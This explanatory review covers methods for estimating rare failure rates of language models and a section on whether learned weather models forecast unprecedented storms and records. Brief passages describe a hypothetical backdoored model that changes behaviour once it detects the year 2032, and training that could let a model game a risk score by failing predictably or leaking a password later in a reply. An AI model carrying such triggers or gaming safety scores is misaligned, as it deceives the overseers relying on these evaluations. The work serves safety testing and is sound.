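$$\Pr(\text{failure})=\sum_x p(x)F(x)=\sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,F(x)\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,F(x_i),$$

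where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are draws from $q$. The only formal condition is that $q$ can produce every failing input that $p$ can.

Suppose a language model outputs the word "tree" only when three particular words appear in its input, and each of them appears independently in 1 input in 100. The true probability is then 1 in a million. A tester who makes each of the three words appear half the time gets "tree" from about 1 input in 8. Each hit has a weight of $(0.01/0.5)^3$, or 8 in a million, and an eighth of that is the true probability of 1 in a million. A thousand such samples give an estimate that is typically within about 8% of the true probability. Plain sampling would need about 143 million inputs for the same precision.

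The method goes wrong when one of the routes to the failure is still rare under $q$. Suppose three other equally rare words also produce "tree" when they appear together, so that the true probability is about 2 in a million. If the tester leaves each of those words at 1 in 100, there is only a 0.1% chance that any of a thousand samples contains all three. In the other 99.9% of cases, the estimate is about 1 in a million, half the true figure, and the tester cannot tell from the results that it is too low. The estimate is still unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is right, because the rare repetition that includes the second route gives a figure about 500 times too high.

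Testers seldom know which words matter, so they often build $q$ by tilting $p$ towards inputs or outputs with a high score:

$$q(x)\propto p(x)\,e^{s(x)/T}.$$

Here $s(x)$ measures how close $x$ comes to the rare event, and a smaller $T$ makes the tilt stronger. With $T=1$, raising the score by 5 points multiplies the relative probability by $e^5$, or about 148. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) applies this to a harmless case. It estimates how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read, using a standard readability index as the score. It combines samples from several tilts, a method called umbrella sampling. Mild tilts produce slightly difficult stories and strong ones produce extreme ones, and the overlap between neighbouring tilts makes it possible to calculate the missing constant in the formula.

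### Many answers to one question

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a correct answer 9,999 times and a made-up fact once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of a bad answer to one fixed question. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that gives bad answers more often. To correct for this, they weight each answer by the probability that the original model would write exactly those words, divided by the probability that the copy would.

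Importance sampling matched the estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. With plain sampling, 500 answers would have only a 5% chance of including even one bad answer that rare. On questions that tempt a model to make up facts or flatter the user, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage grew as the bad answers became rarer. The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a model whose developer keeps them private.

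Angell and colleagues also show why a single answer per question is weak evidence. They gave several models 313 requests that the models should refuse. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B failed on 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely answer, but 74% of the requests produced at least one failure when they drew 10,000 answers to each. An automatic judge classified the answers, and the researchers acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 answer in 10,000 would report a failure on 63% of the requests even if the model never failed. However, the study's judge flagged failures on only 18% of the requests for another model, Olmo-3-7B, so false alarms probably explain only a small part of the 74%.

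The accuracy claims are supported only down to a certain rarity. The reference figures came from 10,000 ordinary answers per question, and one failure in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate between about 1 in 400,000 and 1 in 1,800. The comparison also left out questions with no failures in the 10,000 answers, which tend to have the lowest failure rates. Some published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, and nobody has checked those against direct counts.

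A related method measures the failure where it is common and then extrapolates. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a model with extra training meant to prevent a coding slip. Two thousand runs usually contained no slip, which puts the rate below about 0.15% but doesn't reveal whether the extra training had helped. The researchers therefore used a family of related models in which a number $\alpha$ controls how common the slip is. They measured the failure rate $\hat P_*$ at one convenient setting $\alpha_*$, estimated the slope $\hat s_*$ of its logarithm from the failures found there, and followed a straight line back to the setting $\beta$ of the real model:

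$$\hat P(\beta)=\hat P_*\,e^{(\beta-\alpha_*)\hat s_*}.$$

In the main example, 124 of 1,024 runs at the convenient setting were slips, and the real model lay 5.5 units away. If the real model's true rate is 1 in 100,000, the slope has to be about 1.7 per unit, and a 10% error in the slope changes the estimated rate by a factor of about 2.6. The line also has to stay straight over the whole distance, which no theorem guarantees. Even so, 37 of the 41 estimates came within a factor of three of independent, direct measurements. Each estimate used at most about 1,000 checked runs, for rates down to about 1 in 100,000. These results are some of the best evidence that such estimates work for real language models.

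### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting approaches a rare event in stages. The tester chooses a score $s(x)$ that rises as a run gets closer to the event, and a series of levels $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K$, where reaching $L_K$ means that the event has happened. With $L_0$ below every possible score,

$$\Pr\bigl(s(x)\ge L_K\bigr)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr\bigl(s(x)\ge L_k\mid s(x)\ge L_{k-1}\bigr).$$

If each of six stages has a probability of 1 in 10, the event has a probability of 1 in a million. The tester starts 1,000 runs, keeps the 100 or so that reach the first level, copies each about ten times, and lets the copies develop in different ways. About 100 of the copies then reach the second level, and the tester repeats the process. Six stages take 6,000 runs. If the copies behave like independent runs, the estimate is typically within about 23% of the true probability. Plain sampling would need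 about 18.5 million runs to be as precise. In practice, copies of the same run resemble each other, so the saving is smaller.

Liu and colleagues apply the same idea to text as a model writes it. At several points they pause a set of half-written responses and group them by how likely they seem to end in the rare event. They then even out the group sizes by copying responses in the sparse groups and discarding some in the crowded ones, and they adjust each response's weight so that each group's total weight stays the same. For example, suppose two of 100 half-written children's stories contain unusually difficult words, and each story has a weight of 0.01. After the adjustment there are 50 ordinary stories with a weight of 0.0196 each and 50 difficult ones with a weight of 0.0004 each. If five of the difficult stories end up very hard to read and none of the ordinary ones do, the estimated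 probability of a very hard-to-read story is $5\times0.0004$, or 0.2%.

The original model generates all the text, so testers don't need an altered copy. They can also reuse the responses if they later change the definition of the event, such as by raising the threshold for "hard to read". Under importance sampling, a $q$ built for the old definition may rarely produce the new event. Liu and colleagues sort the responses using the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

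They prove that the estimate is unbiased however the tester sorts the responses. As with importance sampling, an unbiased estimate can still be wrong almost every time, and a poor score makes this likely. In the guided search for heatwaves over France and the US Midwest described earlier, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025, *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*) first tried the usual score, the current temperature. A hot day is a poor predictor of a heatwave weeks later, and the search levelled off at heatwaves expected about once in 100 years, as if nothing hotter were possible. When they instead used a fast AI forecast of the coming temperature as the score, 400 simulations gave accurate results for heatwaves as rare as once in 50,000 years. Without splitting, 400 simulations were reliable only up to about once in 50 years.

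The saving in computation depended on the place and the measure. For events expected once in 10,000 years, the gain exceeded 100-fold on most measures, but for the precision of the French probabilities it peaked at 25-fold and fell to about 10-fold for the rarest events. The researchers could check this because their climate model needed little enough computation to run 50,000 times. With a more demanding model, a tester would have no such reference and might mistake the levelling-off for a real limit.

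### Extrapolating from activations

Importance sampling and splitting give an estimate of zero unless they have at least one example of the failure, but activation extrapolation doesn't need one. The tester runs the model on ordinary inputs, records its activations, fits a distribution to them, and calculates how often that distribution would produce the failure.

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried a version that they call quadratic logit decomposition. Just before a language model chooses its next token, which is a word or part of a word, its state is a list of numbers $v$. The method splits each recorded $v$ into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then combines every $a$ with every $b$, so that $n$ recorded states yield $n^2$ artificial ones, and counts the share that would produce the target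 token:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\bigl|\{(i,j): a^{(i)}+b^{(j)}\in S\}\bigr|,$$

where $S$ is the set of states in which the target token has the highest score. About 65,000 recorded states give 4.3 billion combinations, and a sorting trick makes it possible to count the successful ones without going through them all.

Suppose the word "tree" requires an unusual $a$ and an unusual $b$, each of which occurs in 1 state in 1,000. Among 10,000 recorded states, about ten have the unusual $a$ and about ten have the unusual $b$. If the two parts are independent, there is only a 1% chance that any recorded state has both, but pairing every recorded $a$ with every recorded $b$ gives about 100 successes in 100 million pairs, which correctly estimates the probability as 1 in a million. If the unusual values never occur together, the true probability is zero, but the estimate is the same, and 10,000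 states are too few to distinguish the two cases.

Wu and Hilton compared this method with two forms of importance sampling on three small language models with one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal digits or jumbled English words. For each kind, they chose 256 tokens that the model outputs with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method was limited to the equivalent of about 65,000 model runs. In that many random samples, the chance of seeing the target token at least once ranges from 48% for the most common tokens to less than 0.01% for the rarest.

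Both forms of importance sampling beat the extrapolation, which beat plain sampling. Tilting each position of the input separately worked best on the smallest models, and tilting whole inputs worked best on the larger ones, probably because the effect of one word depends more on the other words in larger models. A simpler extrapolation, which fits a bell curve to the gap in score between the target token and the highest-scoring other token, did barely better than giving the same answer for every token. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the work, Hilton (2025) explains that a bell curve fitted to the bulk of the data did not describe the tail well.

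These experiments differ greatly from real failures. A developer worried about a single token could block it, but the outputs that matter usually take many tokens. The experiments also use random strings whose positions are independent, while neighbouring words in real text depend on each other.

### Scoring an estimate

A ranking of methods also depends on how the researchers penalise errors, because an estimate ten times too low may be worse than one ten times too high. With $p$ for the true probability and $\hat p$ for the estimate, Wu and Hilton used a penalty, the Itakura–Saito loss, of

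$$\frac{p}{\hat p}-\ln\frac{p}{\hat p}-1.$$

The Itakura–Saito loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which importance sampling often returns. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses by rescaling all the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a tester would not have in practice.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a penalty that avoids the rescaling:

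$$\int_{p}^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. With $\alpha=2$ and a negligible $\varepsilon$, the penalty is the same as Wu and Hilton's. With $\alpha=1.5$, after an adjustment that puts common and rare events on the same scale, an estimate ten times too low and one ten times too high both score about 3.0.

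Parulekar and Liu also developed a method that applies multilevel splitting to activations instead of inputs. The score is the target token's margin over the highest-ranked other token, and a fitted distribution keeps the activations realistic. On Wu and Hilton's tokens with $\alpha=1.5$, the new method beat all the earlier methods on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with quadratic logit decomposition on the two-layer model. With $\alpha=2$, quadratic logit decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate, which avoids the heavy penalty for underestimates. Importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, so its lead in the original comparison was probably due partly to the rescaling.

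The "true" probabilities are estimated from 4.3 billion random samples, so they are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion appears about four times in those samples, so its estimate could easily be off by half. Parulekar and Liu's method is also biased when the fitted distribution has the wrong tail, which led to some severe underestimates on hexadecimal strings.

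### When nobody can find a failing input

Importance sampling did best in the original comparison, but the Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes a case in which it would be useless. Wu and Hilton did their work at the same center. Suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 value of its input, and the failure is one particular output. SHA-256 is a standard function that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces the failure, since guessing would take around $2^{256}$ attempts. Yet its probability is easy to state. If the outputs behave like random strings, it is 1 in $2^{256}$.

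A failure that improbable hardly matters in ordinary use, but it does matter if someone knows an input that triggers it and uses it, because the system then fails every time. Hilton's talk gives a more realistic version, a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. To trigger the change directly, a tester would have to forge documents from 2032 with no inconsistent details. The tester could instead fill in the details at random, including the name of the president, and look inside the model for the parts that check them. If three such checks are each passed by 1 input in 1,000, a sample might never include an input that passes all three, but a method that works from activations could still estimate the probability of passing all three and show what the model would do then.

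No existing method can do this for a real language model. Quadratic logit decomposition uses only the last stage of the model's computation, and it assumes without proof that the parts of an activation are independent. Hilton's group has since moved to simpler networks with random weights. They conjecture that a method based on the network's structure can do at least as well as random sampling on anything sampling can estimate. Parulekar and Liu report that later work on wide random networks beat plain sampling, including on some rare events. Trained networks have far more complicated structure, so the conjecture remains open for them.

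### Forecasting the worst query

Users ask many different questions and word them in many ways, so the probability of failure on one question may not be a good guide to the next. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests 25 times each, without trying to provoke failures. The rewording often changed the probability of a bad answer by several orders of magnitude. In one case it raised the estimate from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

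A developer may therefore want to know how bad the worst of $n$ queries will be. Let $R(c)$ be the probability of a bad answer to query $c$. If the queries are independent draws from one distribution, then

$$\Pr\Bigl(\max_{i\le n}R(c_i)>\tau\Bigr)=1-\Pr\bigl(R(c)\le\tau\bigr)^n.$$

If 1 query in 1,000 has more than a 10% chance of a bad answer, a batch of 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of containing at least one such query. Angell and colleagues tested this kind of calculation by estimating the distribution from 30% of their reworded requests, and it reliably predicted the other 70%. The test was fairly easy, because the second group was only a little more than twice as large as the first. They also divided the rewordings at random, so most of the "unseen" queries were new versions of requests in the first group.

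For a much larger batch, counting isn't enough, because the worst query will probably be worse than any in the sample. Extreme value theory deals with this case. Its central theorem is that if the largest value in a growing sample, suitably rescaled, has a limiting distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. In the Gumbel family, the share of values above a high level $\psi$ shrinks roughly as $e^{-(\psi-\mu)/b}$ for some constants $\mu$ and $b$. The logarithm of that share plotted against $\psi$ is therefore roughly a straight line, which a tester can extend beyond the data.

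Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this to forecast the worst query. They give each query the score $\psi=-\log(-\log R)$ and fit a line to the ten highest scores. To find the level $\psi_n$ that one query in $n$ exceeds, set the shrinking share equal to $1/n$, which gives $\psi_n=\mu+b\log n$. Converting the score back into a probability $R_n$ gives a power law:

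$$-\log R_n=e^{-\mu}\,n^{-b}.$$

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies the negative logarithm of the highest failure probability by the same fraction. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a made-up answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The negative logarithm (base 10) has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The forecast for 10,000 queries reduces it by a third again, to about 2.7, which is a probability of about 1 in 460.

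| Queries | Minus the logarithm (base 10) | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |

The power law can't forecast a probability above 100%, however far the tester extends it. Assuming instead that the hundredfold rise continues would give a forecast of 100% at 100,000 queries. The power law is sensitive to its starting points, though. If the worst of the 1,000 queries had a chance of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.03%, about 50 times lower.

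Jones and colleagues used at most 1,000 queries to forecast the risk of the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. They compared these forecasts with those from a baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores. They also forecast the share of queries above a given risk and the chance of at least one bad reply in the batch.

| Forecast | Mean error, extreme value method | Mean error, baseline |
|---|---|---|
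| Probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a given risk | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one bad reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |

(Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.)

A mean error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but the researchers report that 72% of the forecasts for the worst query were within a factor of ten. If the two figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The mean error fell from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 queries to about 1.3 with 1,000. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports that 86% of forecasts that extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

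For safety, underestimating the probability of a failure is worse than overestimating it. The extreme value method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives a probable reason why the method tends to overestimate. The method treats the highest of $M$ scores as one that about 1 query in $M+1$ would exceed, but such a score is on average rarer than that. The fitted line is therefore too steep, which tends to make the forecast too high.

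Small risks also add up across a large batch of queries, so a developer who looked only at the worst one could miss a high chance of at least one bad reply.

For most of these results, Jones and colleagues calculated the probability that a model would write one exact sentence. This takes a single run, but it leaves out replies that express the same content in other words. When they sampled replies from one model and checked them for a keyword, the mean error for the worst query was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but that test was smaller and involved higher probabilities. They also do not prove that the scores have a Gumbel tail. Their argument is partly an analogy with the regular way language models improve with more training.

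### Training for forecastable failure

The straight line fails when a dangerous kind of query is too rare to appear in the evaluation but common enough to turn up in use. The line then describes only the ordinary queries, so the forecast is far too low. A tail that bends upwards has the same effect, even without a separate kind of query.

Schwarzer and Niekum took real messages to chatbots that a filter had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. This weakens the case for relying on forecasts to err on the high side, as Jones and colleagues found they tended to do with machine-written queries.

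Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model instead of the forecasting method. During training they repeatedly split a set of inputs at random into a small group and a large one, forecast the highest scores in the large group from the small group, and adjust the model to reduce

$$\sum_j w_j\,(\text{forecast}_j-\text{actual}_j)^2,$$

where $j$ runs over the highest scores in the large group and $w_j$ sets how much each one counts. A model could reduce this sum by failing more often in a predictable way. In one trial without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the worst failure probability rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version therefore allows a score to influence training only in the direction that lowers it.

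The researchers tested this training in a game in which a language model has to keep a password secret. One rare and difficult kind of prompt made up 0.32% of all prompts, so a sample of 44 had an 87% chance of containing none, while a batch of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one. The training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training that only lowered the risk. In a second test, in which an agent crosses a grid with traps, the factor was 14, about the same as the 15 from ordinary training for better performance. When the researchers also corrected the remaining forecasts with a fitted formula, the factors were 52 for their training and 26 for ordinary training.

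The password game result is less useful than it looks, because both kinds of training lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, and an exact forecast hardly matters at that point. A gentler version of the training, which changes the model as little as possible, is a better test. It cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the real toxic prompts, where the forecast improved for 33 of 40 sets of prompts.

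Training a model on a risk score can also make the score misleading. This score covered only the first token of a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer replies from each version of a larger model. The original leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained versions in none. The researchers tested only new sets of the same kinds of input used in training, so the results don't show that failures on other kinds of input would become easier to forecast.

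### The distribution behind the number

These estimates all apply to the distribution of inputs that the tester specified, or to a single fixed input. Wu and Hilton's experiments estimate probabilities for random strings, and Angell and colleagues estimate them for particular wordings of particular questions. Jones and colleagues assume that the queries a deployed model receives come from the same distribution as the evaluation queries, and they did not study what happens when the distribution changes.

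As the calculation for a shift in use showed, a small share of new inputs can cause more failures than all the old inputs. The rarer failures are on the old inputs, the smaller that share needs to be. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, with enough inputs, two distributions can be almost identical by standard measures and still have worst scores that differ by any amount.

The methods can't correct for this. In importance sampling, an input with $p(x)=0$ has a weight of zero however often $q$ produces it. Splitting multiplies probabilities computed under $p$, and extreme value theory extends a line through the scores of inputs drawn from $p$. A tester who expects a new kind of input, such as photographs of handwritten notes, has to add it to $p$ and guess how common it will be. If that guess is off by a factor of ten, the new input's contribution to the estimated failure probability is off by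 the same factor.

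## Weather forecasting as a test of unseen extremes

Estimates of rare failures assume a distribution of inputs, so they don't show how a model behaves outside it. Weather forecasting lets researchers observe that behavior directly. Detailed global records go back to 1979, so researchers can easily check whether a storm or heatwave is more extreme than anything in a model's training data. They can also check whether a forecast is physically consistent, because the physics is well understood.

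Learned forecasting models can also be compared with a strong baseline, physics-based models, which calculate future weather from equations for the motion, heat and moisture of the air. These equations don't depend on which storms happened in the past, although the models also use approximations that introduce errors. An event that both kinds of model miss may have been unpredictable, but if only the learned model misses it, the fault probably lies in that model's training or design.

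Learned models now usually beat physics-based ones on ordinary forecast scores. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, report that Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading physics-based forecast on 90% of 1,380 measures. But *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that learned models still rely on physics-based ones for their training data and usually for the starting state of each forecast.

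### How a learned forecaster works

Let $\mathbf{x}(t)$ be the state of the atmosphere at time $t$, a long list of temperatures, winds, pressures and humidities around the globe. A neural network $\mathcal{N}$ with adjustable numbers $\theta$ predicts the state one step later:

$$\mathbf{x}(t+\Delta t)=\mathcal{N}_\theta(\mathbf{x}(t)).$$

A model that forecasts six hours at a time makes a five-day forecast in 20 steps, using each step's output as the input to the next. FourCastNet, an early model of this kind, tracks 20 quantities at about a million points, so each state contains about 20 million numbers.

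The training data usually comes from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. The years 1979 to 2015 contain about 54,000 six-hourly snapshots. Training typically adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the average squared difference between the predicted snapshot and the real one. An intense storm covers few points in few snapshots, so it has little effect on this average.

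Training a model to minimize squared error also favors forecasts near the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm's central pressure is equally likely to be 960 or 1,000 hPa, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 980 hPa, a value that may never occur. Models trained this way tend to blur extremes even when their training data includes many of them.

### Training without strong storms

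In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn about strong storms from weak ones by withholding the strong storms from training. They prepared five versions of the training data and trained FourCastNet five times on each, from different random initializations, which gave 25 models.

| Training data | Snapshots removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
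|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | 25%, none with a strong tropical storm | About the same as with full data |
| No strong storms | The 25% with a strong tropical storm | Far too weak |
| No strong storms in the western Pacific | Those with a strong storm there | Much better in that region than with no strong storms |
| No strong storms in the North Atlantic | Those with a strong storm there | Much better in that region than with no strong storms |

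A snapshot counted as having a strong storm if the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. In ERA5, which understates storm strength, this roughly corresponds to Category 3 or above on the five-point hurricane scale. The test used 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. Each model forecast each storm from 51 slightly different starting states, and there were 5,100 forecasts for each version of the training data.

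One of the storms was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 85 miles an hour within a day in September 2023. The models trained on the full data and those trained with random data removed predicted this strengthening about a day late, and almost all their forecasts reached Category 5. In every forecast from the models trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and then slowly strengthened again, and its pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days.

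The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began before the storm had become strong, the models trained without strong storms predicted the first day of strengthening reasonably well. The predicted strengthening then slowed sharply near 988 hPa, the limit of their training data. When a forecast began with the storm already past that limit, these models predicted that it would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable and was about to break down.

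The random removals rule out the simplest explanation, that the models had too little data. The models trained without strong storms were also about as good as the others at forecasting global weather, the paths of storms, and the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms, so those scores would not have revealed the weakness. Their forecasts showed no sign of error either. They looked like ordinary forecasts of a moderate storm, and an emergency planner who relied on one would have prepared for a Category 3 storm.

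The experiment is some of the clearest evidence that a model can do well on everyday inputs and fail on extreme ones, because the researchers controlled exactly what the model had seen. However, the gap between the training storms and the test storms was unusually wide. A model trained on the full record has seen Category 5 storms, and the next record-breaking storm may be only slightly stronger. The models trained without strong storms got about 8 hPa past their limit, so they might have coped with a storm just beyond it. Sun and colleagues tested only one model, which predicts a single outcome instead of a range, but they expect other models to have the same weakness because they learn in a similar way.

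*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a different kind of model, one that generates artificial rainstorms. Researchers trained it without 96 extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, and it still produced storms in the excluded range. However, the researchers had instructed it to generate extreme storms, whereas a forecasting model has to predict an extreme storm without being told that one is coming.

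### Learning from storms elsewhere

The training data for the models trained without strong tropical storms still included many pressures below 988 hPa, from storms outside the tropics, but those examples didn't help the models. Tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released by condensing water and have their strongest winds near the centre, while storms at higher latitudes depend on contrasts between warm and cold air. Low pressure usually comes with strong winds in the tropics, but the link is much weaker at higher latitudes.

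Training on strong tropical storms from another ocean helped. Models trained without any strong storms from the western Pacific still predicted strengthening for all 13 test storms there, and on three of them they did about as well as models trained on the full data. Where they did worse, it may be because they were trained on fewer strong storms, since about half of those in the record occurred in the western Pacific.

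Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied a rainstorm in Dubai in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*. They name two ways a model might forecast a local event stronger than any in its training data for that place. In extrapolation, it learns from weaker events of the same kind in the same place. In translocation, it learns from equally strong or stronger events of the same kind elsewhere.

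A storm struck the United Arab Emirates in April 2024. Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier report in *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* that Dubai Airport received 144 millimetres of rain in 24 hours, about a year and a half's worth. Averaged over a square 100 kilometres wide, the 12-hour rainfall in the ERA5 reanalysis peaked at 60 millimetres, compared with a maximum of 33 millimetres for that area in the training data.

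GraphCast predicted a peak of 55 millimetres five days ahead and about 41 millimetres eight days ahead, both well above any value for that location in its training data. FuXi, another learned model, got the timing right, but its five-day forecast stayed below 33 millimetres. A physics-based model also forecast the storm fairly well, so although GraphCast could handle the event, its success doesn't show an advantage over physics-based forecasting.

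Sun and colleagues think translocation is the likely explanation. The winds and humidity over Dubai were each within the range of the local record, but their combination, an exceptional flow of moist air from the south, was new. The training data included many storms of the same kind elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, with as much rain or more. The researchers also found that regions as far away as the eastern Atlantic and the eastern Pacific had some influence on GraphCast's six-hour rainfall forecast for Dubai.

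This evidence is indirect, because the map of influences shows which inputs affected one forecast but not which past storms the model learned from to make it. To settle the question, researchers would have to retrain GraphCast without the similar storms, which Sun and colleagues considered too expensive. But a second result supports their explanation. GraphCast's five-day forecasts were poor for the five heaviest rainfalls from storms of this kind between 2020 and 2023, which all exceeded 90 millimetres in 12 hours and were therefore extreme even by the standards of the whole hemisphere. Its success in Dubai therefore probably depended on having many comparable storms in its training data.

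### Checking a forecast against physics

Another way to test what a model has learned is to check whether its winds and pressures fit together. In a tropical cyclone, air circles a centre of low pressure. The pressure difference pulls the air inwards, while the centrifugal effect of its circular motion and the Coriolis effect of the Earth's rotation push it outwards. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, where friction matters, these nearly cancel out. This is the gradient-wind balance:

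$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV.$$

Here $V$ is the wind speed, $r$ is the distance from the storm's centre, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, and $f$ is a number that depends on latitude. $Z$ is the height at which the air has a given pressure, and it dips towards the centre.

Suppose the wind is 50 metres per second at 50 kilometres from the centre, at a latitude of 20 degrees. The right-hand side is 0.05 + 0.0025, or 0.0525 metres per second squared. Dividing by $g$ shows that $Z$ must rise by about 5.4 metres for each kilometre away from the centre. A forecast that combined this slope with a wind of 40 metres per second would break the balance, because that wind requires a slope of 3.5 metres per kilometre.

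Sun and colleagues found that Category 5 storms in ERA5 satisfy the balance at all distances from the centre, but that FourCastNet's forecasts violate it within about 200 kilometres. Models trained on the full data predicted the storms' strength far better than models trained without strong storms, but were no more consistent with the balance. Violating the balance is therefore probably not the main reason the models trained without strong storms failed. Researchers often propose adding the equation to the training loss, but this might make the winds more realistic without helping the model forecast storms stronger than those in its training data.

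*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* gives further evidence that accurate forecasts don't require faithful physics. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks to run the weather backwards. Physics-based equations break down quickly in reverse because processes that normally smooth out small differences amplify them. But one learned model could reconstruct the weather with useful accuracy up to 6.5 days back, compared with 9.1 days ahead for forecasts. The learned models also lacked the butterfly effect, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow very fast.

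The researchers attribute both oddities to training data that leaves out small, fast processes, and they think the same omission makes the forecasts more accurate. When they shortened the time steps of Pangu-Weather, a machine-learning model from Huawei, from 24 hours to one hour, small differences grew more realistically, but the range of useful forecasts fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. A model can therefore become less accurate as it becomes more physically realistic in this respect, so a good average score is weak evidence that its forecast of an unprecedented storm will follow the physics.

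### Record heat, cold and wind

One storm, or even 20, may be unrepresentative. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) instead uses every local heat, cold and wind record over land outside Antarctica in 2020. A heat record is a temperature above the highest value in ERA5 for the same grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Checking each cell twice a day yielded 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

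These numbers are large because one heatwave can break records in thousands of neighbouring cells, so they represent far fewer independent events. They are still a small part of the year's weather. Each of the 244,450 cells was checked 732 times, and about 1 check in 1,100 found a heat record.

Zhang and colleagues compared three learned models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). Across all the data, GraphCast and FuXi beat HRES on temperature at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast is made), and all three models beat it on wind at nearly all lead times. But HRES beat all three on record-breaking heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. Its advantage was greatest for short forecasts and shrank beyond five days. The results for 2018 were similar.

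The learned models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft cap near the local maximum in the training data. HRES's error stayed nearly constant for cold records, and it underestimated heat and wind records only slightly. Comparing one learned model with another is a poor safeguard, since they tended to be wrong about the same records, possibly because they had learned from the same data.

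A temperature that breaks the record in Brussels may be routine in Madrid, so a global model's training data may already include similar values from elsewhere, and translocation could have helped in many of these cases. GraphCast still performed worse than HRES, even though its training data ran up to 2019 and may have included values from the same places at least as extreme as some of the 2020 records.

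### Scoring only the record days

Testing forecasts only on days when a record fell can reward bad forecasting. Suppose one forecaster is honest and another adds 3°C to each of the first's forecasts. If the honest forecasts are typically 3°C too low on record days, the second forecaster looks perfect on those days, despite being 3°C too hot on nearly every other day. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma, because a forecaster judged only on disasters has a reason to always predict disaster.

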